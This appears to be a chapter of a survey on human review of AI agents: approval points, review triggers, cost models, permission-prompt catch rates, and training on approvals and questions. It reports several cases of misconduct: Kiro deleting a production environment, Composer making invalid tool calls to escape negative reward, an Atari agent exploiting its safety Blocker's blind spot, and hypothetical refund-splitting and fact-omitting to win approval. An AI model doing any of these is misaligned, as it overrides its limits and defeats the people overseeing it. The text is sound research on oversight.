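In practice, a person often has to judge whether the agent's work is safe and correct. A *human verification point* is a defined place in a task where a person reviews, approves, corrects or rejects that work. At later points, the person usually has more information but can change less.

| Verification point | Example in the shop | What the person can still change |
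|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A manager reads the planned steps before the agent starts | The whole course of the task |
| Approval of one action | A clerk sees a refund call for 900 dollars and allows or blocks it | That refund and whatever follows it |
| Handling an exception | The agent finds no matching order and hands the case over | How to resolve the case |
| Review of the result | A clerk reads the finished case before the email goes out | The email, but not a refund already paid |
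| Later audit | An auditor reads a sample of last month's cases | Future rules, and any money the shop can recover |

Atlassian, a maker of project management software, uses several of these points in HULA, a set of coding agents built into its product Jira. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* describes how the system reads a work item, writes a plan, writes the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the code into the main version. Engineers can refine the plan, review the code and guide the agents at several stages. In *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues (2024) evaluated HULA inside the company, partly through a survey. Lyu's slides on the paper give the survey's size as 109. According to *AppLooper* (2026), engineers felt that HULA saved planning and coding effort on some straightforward tasks, but they still had concerns about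 code quality. Atlassian also counts about 900 merged pull requests, but these all passed review, so they don't show how many faults the engineers caught or missed.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype for agents that browse the web and run code. It includes every review point in the table except the later audit. The user edits and accepts a plan before work starts, approves risky actions, answers questions when the agent is stuck, and can trace the steps behind the final answer. In a study with twelve users, four asked for a third option besides approving or rejecting an action. A clerk who sees a refund of 400 dollars that should be 40 would also want a third option.

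### Approving and supervising

An agent that needs approval waits for a person to decide, while a supervised agent keeps working as a person watches and can interrupt it. If the clerk overseeing an agent that issues refunds goes to lunch, refunds stop under approval but continue unwatched under supervision. Supervision suits long tasks with reversible steps, such as drafting code, but not a payment that goes through in a second, because the person has too little time to interrupt it.

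With experience, users of coding agents tend to move from approving actions to supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

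That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that they catch more errors. Someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the approval prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Users also interrupt for other reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure how many errors users let pass.

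Harder tasks also get less human involvement. Among tool calls made through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures rely on Claude's classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any review its customers did elsewhere.

### What sends a case to a person

A team that can't review everything an agent does needs a rule for choosing what to review. The simplest rule assigns each type of action a fixed risk class. Magentic-UI's developers label each type as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a language model judges whether each proposed click needs approval.

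Requiring approval for fixed classes of action is predictable, but an action's type is a poor guide to its consequences. Six of the twelve Magentic-UI users thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Fixed classes can also miss errors that add up. A rule that sends refunds above $500 to a clerk would miss twenty wrong refunds of $40, and an agent trained with that rule in place might learn to split a $900 refund into two to avoid review.

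Users can weaken a fixed rule when it interrupts them too often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands skip the approval prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

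A second kind of trigger relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty. Magentic-UI instructs its orchestrator to ask the user for help only after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, coding and reading files. The system completed 30.3% of the tasks without a user and 51.9% with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each task. It completed 42.6% with a simulated user that had no plans but ran on a stronger model than the agents.

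The agent asked the informed user for help in only 10% of tasks. In another 18%, the user supplied the final answer because the agent had none. About 48% of tasks still failed, so in at least 20% the agent failed without asking for help or leaving the answer to the user. Mozannar and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But the simulated user read every plan patiently and had better information than most clerks would. Its hints also gave away the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agent answered.

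The harness could instead read the probability the model assigns to its own answer and send any answer whose probability is below a threshold to a clerk. This fails when the agent is confidently wrong. If training rewards answers but never "I don't know", as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the agent may express little doubt even when it should.

An outside detector can flag cases for human review without relying on the agent's own assessment. The shop could run the agent several times on the same complaint and call a clerk if the proposed refunds differ. That would catch an agent that proposes 40 dollars in one run and 400 in another, but it would miss an error that all the runs share, such as a second refund for a customer who already received a refund by phone that isn't in the order record.

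Another option is to have a separate model check the agent's actions for danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. The system escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

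On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which doesn't clearly permit it to overwrite the project's shared history.

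### When review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's proposal is wrong, $L$ the loss if it goes through, $c$ the share of errors that the reviewer catches and $k$ the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is $pL$. With review, the shop pays $k$ and still loses $(1-c)pL$ on average. Review therefore pays when

$$c\,p\,L>k$$

Suppose 2% of proposed refunds are wrong, each wrong one costs $500, and each review takes $5 of a clerk's time. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per proposed refund, so review breaks even if the clerk catches 50% of the errors. A clerk who catches 70% saves $7 per review, while one who catches 40% saves $4, which is less than the review costs.

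The cost $k$ should also include delays and refunds that the clerk wrongly rejects. If a single mistake could ruin the business, the average loss is the wrong measure, and the shop may sensibly pay for reviews that don't meet this condition.

A good trigger raises $p$ among the cases that people see. Suppose 1,000 refunds include 20 wrong ones, and a detector flags 100 cases that contain 10 of them. If reviewers catch 70% of the wrong refunds they see, reviewing everything costs 5,000 dollars and saves 7,000. Reviewing only the flagged cases costs 500 dollars and saves 3,500, so the shop ends up 1,000 dollars better off. But 13 wrong refunds go through instead of 6. If those errors harm people whose losses the shop has not counted, the cheaper arrangement is worse for them.

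The same condition shows why one confidence threshold can't suit every case. If the agent's confidence $q$ is an accurate estimate of its chance of being right, review pays when

$$q<1-\frac{k}{cL}$$

If a review costs 5 dollars and catches 70% of errors, it is worthwhile when the agent's confidence is below about 98.6% for a possible loss of 500 dollars, or about 82% for a loss of 40. If an overconfident agent reports 99% but is right only 95% of the time, the shop skips a review that would have prevented an average of 17.50 dollars in losses when 500 dollars is at stake.

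The catch rate is the hardest number to estimate. A clerk can stop a wrong refund only if the screen shows the action that will actually be carried out, the clerk understands what is wrong with it, there is time to check, and the rejection takes effect. If each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones hold, the clerk stops 66% of errors. At 80% each, the clerk stops only 41%, and the review in the example is no longer worth its cost.

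### Plans that look right

Reading an agent's plan can help a person prevent errors early, provided that they can recognise a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo handled six everyday tasks with simulated tools. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result.

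Before the study, the researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones. They asked each participant whether the plan could produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as *calibrated* if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. The ranges below cover the four groups.

| Task | Original plan | Participants with calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results, no user involvement | Correct results, users involved in plan and actions |
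|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

People trusted most plans, good or bad. The clearest case is the currency task, whose plan put two transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone changed the plan. The tutorial had explained the one-action limit, yet at least 73% of participants in every group trusted the plan.

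The other low figures are less serious than they look. The credit card plan had a flaw, but the agent still got the right result in 78% of its unassisted runs. Someone who trusted that plan could reasonably expect success, though the study counts the judgement as miscalibrated.

In the trip to Japan task, the plan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found that error by reading the plan, because the itinerary wasn't in it. Participants who checked individual actions got significantly better results on this task, though most runs still failed.

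Users' edits also lowered the average quality of all three correct plans, though they slightly improved the currency plan, and the alarm task went wrong more often. Across the six tasks, involving users in both stages produced correct results 56% of the time, compared with 54% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their involvement also made the work more mentally demanding. Experience didn't clearly help either, as participants who knew automatic assistants better were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had carried out its task correctly.

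The participants were crowd workers using an older model and an unfamiliar interface, so a clerk who processes refunds every day should recognise more errors. But the shop can't confirm this just by seeing that clerks edit plans, because most participants did that too. Of the 121 who could edit a plan, 104 did so at least once. The same caution applies to Claude Code, where users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may just have preferences about how the work should proceed.

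### Approving the fiftieth command

A person who approves actions one at a time can see exactly what the agent is about to do, but may have to decide dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

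To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions.

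At a catch rate of 13.6%, the shop's 5-dollar review would save only 1.36 dollars per case. A wrong refund would have to cost more than about 1,840 dollars to justify the review. A quick click costs far less than 5 dollars, so an approval prompt may be worth having even when people give it little attention, but the approval is then weak evidence that someone checked.

Human approval also added little to the classifier in this test. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

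The testers may have been less careful than real developers because they had no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous. A developer's knowledge of the project might matter more when a command looks ordinary but targets the wrong database. Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default for several of its paid plans.

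Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

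Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers use. Its test shows that hurried approval works poorly, but doesn't show the same of careful review. A shop could test its own clerks the same way by occasionally showing them a wrong refund that the payment system won't execute.

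Zhang and colleagues' survey describes human corrections as accurate, which is plausible when someone takes the trouble to make one. But an approval often means only that nobody objected, so approvals may be unreliable rewards if developers later use them in training.

### When the agent's permissions bypass the review

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage involving Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Decoder, citing four people who spoke to the Financial Times, reports that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two outages in which engineers let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening.

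Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption. It attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It says the event affected one service for tracking cloud costs in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. It has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

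The two accounts of the December outage are partly compatible. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. A misconfigured role can explain why the system allowed the deletion, but not why the agent chose to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same, so the permissions would have needed fixing even with a better agent.

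The public accounts don't establish what the engineers saw before the deletion. They may have approved the command without understanding its consequences, or Kiro may not have shown it to them, leaving them nothing to review. Either way, a rule requiring two signatures protects the system only if the software that carries out the deletion can't run without both. Someone watching the agent could have interrupted it only if they noticed before the deletion took effect.

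Working out afterwards what went wrong can be difficult too. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a later series of incidents. The reference disappeared before the meeting that was to discuss the document. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. An auditor would need the original record of each command, who approved it and what the approver saw, because a summary can change.

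Some of the conditions for effective review are also legal requirements in the European Union. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

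## Training on human decisions and learning when to ask

When a clerk approves, rejects or corrects a refund, the shop also gets a record it can use to train its agent. Zhang and colleagues expect such records to complement the reward because human corrections, though rare, are accurate. They cite no evidence for this, and the experiments only partly support it. How much the records help depends largely on which decisions developers record and what kind of training signal they turn them into.

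### What a decision becomes

Developers can turn a human decision into a reward, a *demonstration* (an example the model learns to imitate), or a *preference pair* (two responses and a record of which one the person preferred). Training on a preference pair makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

| Decision | Usual training signal | What the signal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
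| Approval | Positive reward | Whether the clerk read the request, and whether another action was better |
| Rejection | Negative reward | What was wrong, and what the agent should have done |
| Edit | Demonstration, preference pair or cost | Which changes mattered, and which faults the clerk left in |
| Interruption | Negative reward, or a demonstration if the person takes over | Why the person stepped in, and which earlier step caused the problem |

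An edit carries the most information. Suppose the agent drafts an 80-word email promising 400 dollars, and the clerk changes the sum to 40 but leaves a clumsy apology. A model trained to imitate the corrected email learns both the right sum and the clumsy apology. If the developers use the draft and the corrected email as a preference pair, the apology has little effect on training because it appears in both. If they instead penalize the agent by the share of words changed, promising ten times the right sum brings only about 1% of the penalty for an email the clerk rewrites completely.

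*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared training by imitation with training on preference pairs. A language model played the user and edited another model's summaries and emails to suit hidden style preferences. A "strong" editor applied every preference, while a "weak" one applied only some. After training, the team measured how much the strong editor still changed, relative to the length of the text.

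| Training method | Summaries, strong editor's data | Summaries, weak editor's data | Emails, strong editor's data | Emails, weak editor's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating the weak editor's summaries hardly helped, which fits the team's theory that a model trained by imitation keeps whatever flaws the editor failed to fix. Training on preference pairs depends less on how thorough each edit is, but it needs logs that cover enough different responses. Combining the methods worked very well for summaries but poorly for the weak editor's emails. The team analysed learning from edit costs only in theory, and no people took part in the experiments.

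Interruptions are harder to interpret. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two ways robotics researchers use them. RLIF gives a negative reward when a person intervenes, so people need to step in at the right time but don't need to act perfectly afterwards. HIL-SERL also stores the person's corrective actions as demonstrations, so the quality of those actions matters more.

Neither signal includes the reason for the interruption. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. Participants stepped in to correct errors, to add a preference they hadn't mentioned, or to work a drop-down menu that the agent couldn't handle. A negative reward for every interruption would penalise the agent for failing to follow instructions that nobody had given it.

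### Learning to block from people who block

An early experiment in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn an Atari game without ever doing something its overseer considered catastrophic. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a new agent play at reduced speed. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

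| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was probably because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, it rarely met the penalty, and further training weakened the avoidance. A fully trained agent that always chose its most likely action still attempted 0.079 catastrophes per game, and the rate fell to zero when the team stopped updating its weights. This is a reason to leave the gate on while an agent is still learning, even after it seems to have learned the rule.

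Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames, until the agent found a corner at the top of the screen where the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger. Deaths then rose almost to the unsupervised level. The team looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it, and deaths fell by a factor of 20. The overseers were researchers who had designed the experiment, and they still made enough labelling mistakes to weaken the Blocker.

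Saunders and colleagues also calculated how long a person must watch:

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

Here $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is about 4.4 hours. Collecting examples of the agent's mistakes takes longer as the agent improves. After it had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

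### Training on what users accept

Guo and colleagues similarly trained models to predict, at each step of a language agent's work, whether the user would intervene. They report that training improved prediction accuracy by 61.4–63.4% over the untrained models, and that people rated a live agent with such a predictor 36.8% more useful. But because the predictor imitates users, it is unlikely to flag dangers they habitually overlook.

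Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains directly on its users' decisions. Its Tab model suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward in simplified form. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

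$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ exceeds 25%. The method needs decisions about the current version's suggestions, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of opportunities to make suggestions was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer distractions.

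Labels based on users' decisions lose a lot of information. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press the key to accept it within ten seconds. The label is the same whether the programmer disliked the suggestion or stopped to answer the phone.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor says that the training objective is noisy and that progress requires large batches. Its signal is almost the reverse of the one in Zhang and colleagues' claim, because Cursor has an enormous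 number of decisions and each one is unreliable.

### The price of a question

An agent can also ask for help before it acts, but ordinary reward for correct answers can train it out of admitting doubt. To teach it to ask, developers can give 1 for success and subtract a price $c$ for each question. If the shop's agent settles 70% of complaints correctly by itself and 95% after a question, asking is worthwhile when

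$$0.95-c>0.70,\quad\text{so}\quad c<0.25$$

These are averages, and a good policy would ask about some complaints and not others. Suppose a question raises success from 94% to 95% on the half of complaints that are clear, and from 46% to 95% on the half that are unclear. The next table shows what an ideal learner would do under different penalties for asking if a question really costs the shop 0.10.

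| Price in training | Complaints the agent asks about | Success rate | Value to the shop after the real cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | All | 95% | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | Unclear ones | 94.5% | 0.895 |
| 0.60 | None | 70% | 0.70 |

When the penalty for asking is 0.005, the agent asks even when the answer hardly matters, which burdens customers and clerks. When it is 0.60, the agent guesses whenever a complaint is unclear. The higher penalty does more harm in this example, but the lower one could be worse if the clerk were busier.

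GRPO can distort the penalty for asking a question even when that penalty is set correctly. If four attempts to handle a complaint all succeed and only one of them asked a question, a tiny penalty discourages asking as strongly as a large one, just as the size of the penalty for a blocked action made almost no difference.

Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. With Tab's simplified reward values, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would earn −0.05 on average, while a question would earn 0. According to Jackson and colleagues, the incentive never reversed, so the agent would have edited less and less. They noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

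The right penalty for asking also depends on which other agents need the clerk. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person's limited attention, with rules for when each agent searches, works or asks and which question the person answers. Suppose answering one question would raise the chance of getting a 40-dollar refund right by 25 percentage points, and answering another would raise the chance for a 900-dollar refund by 10 points. The answers would save 10 and 90 dollars on average, so the clerk should take the larger refund first, even though the answer raises the chance of getting it right by less.

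*PACT* (2026) trains a model for robots that assist people, with separate costs for interrupting a person and for acting wrongly. The robot asks when its estimated probability that a question is needed exceeds the cost of interrupting divided by the cost of acting wrongly. If a question costs $5 and an error costs $500, the threshold is 1%. This rule assumes that an answer always prevents the error, but in the shop 5% of complaints still go wrong after a question.

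Any such threshold needs a reliable probability estimate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses a weaker model that hands work to a stronger one when it predicts that it will fail. Its proofs and simulations show that the benefit of handing off work depends on how closely the weaker model's confidence matches its actual chance of success. The paper leaves open whether the confidence signals of current language models are good enough.

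### Can training teach an agent to ask?

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents recognise what they don't know. They put three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could fill a gap by asking a language model that simulated a human. The model returned the stored answer if the question was relevant and the words "irrelevant question" if it wasn't.

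With all the information supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models tested. No model solved more than 12% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked for only 14% of the missing information. Opus asked for 61% of it, but often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

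Most gaps became visible only during the work. Opus found 11% of them when it could read the task description but not open the database. A person who approves the agent's plan before it starts would probably miss most of them too.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model earned 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. On 30 held-out tasks of each kind, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of typical gaps.

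If we count only the reward for each question, asking raises the agent's expected reward when the chance of hitting a gap in the instructions exceeds 25%. In a task with four gaps, a hit also adds 0.25 to the reward at the end, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. An agent could therefore gain by asking even if only one question in six was useful, which few customers would tolerate. Every task also contained gaps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model avoids unnecessary questions when its instructions are complete.

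Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate these skills. In their experiments, models that had only a prompt to guide them asked about every query or asked vague questions. Their training uses a label for whether the query was really ambiguous to reward the decision to ask. For the question itself, the reward is the increase in the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer $y$ of task $x$ once it has read the user's reply $u$:

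$$\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,u)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If the reply raises the probability of the correct refund from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is $\ln 4\approx1.39$. A polite question that leaves the probability unchanged earns zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) justifies this measure of usefulness on the grounds that existing human annotations mostly reward fluent questions. But the calculation needs the correct answer, so the shop could use it only on cases it has already settled.

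Expert help seems to matter most on hard tasks. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) trained a Minecraft agent to consult a human expert. They report that success rose by 32% on tasks of normal difficulty and by nearly 70% on very difficult ones.

Many of these experiments simulate the user, which makes them repeatable but also makes asking look easier than it is. In *LHAW* (2026), as in the test by Trinh and colleagues, the simulated user has the missing information and keeps answering questions without losing patience. Some people in Guo and colleagues' study didn't think to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one, so they might not have given a useful answer if asked earlier.

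### Only reviewed actions get labels

If the shop sends only refunds above 500 dollars to a clerk, its records contain none of the clerk's decisions about smaller ones. Cursor has the same problem, because it can't observe whether a user would have accepted a suggestion that Tab didn't show. Guo and colleagues excluded users who rarely intervened from their training and test data.

An agent can also learn to influence which of its actions get a label. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

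Cursor's training method partly compensates for missing labels by letting the model act with some randomness, so Tab sometimes shows a suggestion it would usually withhold. The shop can't issue refunds at random, so it can review a random sample of them instead. If it checks 45 of 900 small refunds and finds two wrong, it can estimate that about 40 of the 900 are wrong, and give each checked case 20 times the weight in training. The estimate is rough, and random checks will rarely find a harm that occurs once in 100,000 actions.

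### Reviewers make mistakes

Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for an approved command and 0 for a rejected one, and reviewers with that catch rate approve 97% of harmless commands. A harmless command then earns 0.97 on average and a dangerous one 0.864. The harmless command still earns more, but the difference is about 0.11, instead of the 1 it would be if reviewers made no mistakes. If the dangerous command also completes the task more often, the reward for completion can easily outweigh that difference.

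With enough data, training can average out random mistakes, as Cursor's large batches do, but not a mistake that every reviewer makes, such as approving a second refund because the first one, made by telephone, isn't on the screen.

Another reply is that human judgement need not be the only reward. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (2022) points out that an agent can still learn a good policy from bad advice if it also optimises the reward from its environment. This works when the environment's reward is reliable. But Zhang and colleagues recommend human signals when that reward is scarce, late or noisy, which is also when it offers the least protection against a reviewer's errors.

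### Rewarding approval

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute it largely to training on human preferences. People who compare answers often prefer the agreeable one, the reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns to agree. They add that sycophancy can affect an agent's plans as well as its conversation, for instance when the agent reports only the tool results that support the user's view.

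An approval reward could have the same effect on the shop's agent. Suppose clerks approve 60% of refund requests when the agent mentions that the receipt is missing, and 90% when it doesn't. Omitting that fact raises the agent's average reward from 0.6 to 0.9, whether or not the customer deserves the refund. This example extends the research on sycophancy from answers to requests for approval, and none of the experiments here tests that extension directly.

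Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because they are trying to get work done and notice when the agent doesn't help. That is plausible for an agent that stops editing code, but less convincing for a missing receipt, because the agent has misled the clerk who would have to complain.

Using later outcomes in training gives some protection. Cursor looks at whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply, and the shop could wait to see whether a refund still stands after the monthly accounts are checked. It could also have the harness, not the agent, write the summary that the clerk reads. Some reviewers, such as auditors, should give verdicts that never enter the reward. If clerks approve more and more of the agent's requests while these auditors find as many wrong refunds as before, the agent has become better at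 getting approval without handling refunds any better.

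## Training an orchestrator to direct other agents

An orchestrator has to judge when to hand part of a complaint to a sub-agent, much as an agent that can consult a clerk has to judge whether the answer is worth the interruption. Delegating may improve the result, but it uses time and tokens, and the sub-agent's answer may be wrong.

In *orchestration*, one agent decides during the task how to divide the work and which agent does each part. The shop's orchestrator might handle a complaint about a broken kettle by itself, but create three sub-agents for a disputed order of 200 kettles. In a *fixed workflow*, the developers decide in advance that one model reads the order, another checks the returns policy and a third writes the email, whatever the complaint. In a *debate*, several agents answer the same question and criticise each other's answers until a judge or a vote decides the final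 answer. A group of equal agents works in parallel on copies or parts of a task, with no agent in charge.

Zhang points out in the survey of orchestration traces that the structure of a multi-agent system affects what training can reward. Each time an orchestrator delegates, it makes a recorded decision that can receive its own reward, whereas in a debate it is more natural to reward a message.

### Five decisions

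An *orchestration trace* is the record of a run by a system in which an orchestrator directs other agents. It is a graph because the work branches when the orchestrator creates sub-agents and joins again when it combines their results. Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions.

| Decision | Example in the shop | How existing methods handle it |
|---|---|---|
| When to create a sub-agent | Does this complaint need a separate check of the returns policy? | Bonuses for parallel work, or an estimate of the task's complexity |
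| Whom to choose | The cheap policy agent or the expensive one? | A trained critic that predicts how well each choice will turn out |
| What to communicate | Does the email agent get the refund amount or the whole order record? | Substituting other messages to see how the result changes |
| How to combine results | One agent reports a price of 40 dollars and another reports 36 | A language model that summarises the reports |
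| When to stop | Is the case settled, or does it need another check? | An outside check or a step limit |

Research covers these decisions unevenly. Of the 84 works in the survey's collection, eight attach a training or design signal to the orchestrator's decisions, and two attach one to messages. Only one of those two estimates what would have happened with a different message. The collection is selective, so these counts don't measure the whole field.

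Methods for combining sub-agents' results also need more work, because none of those collected here models how certain each report is. Modeling this would matter when one agent read a price of 40 dollars in the database and another inferred 36 dollars from the customer's message.

As of 4 May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. Ideally, the orchestrator would weigh the benefit of another step against its cost, as the shop does with human review. It would then spend longer checking a 900-dollar refund than a 40-dollar one.

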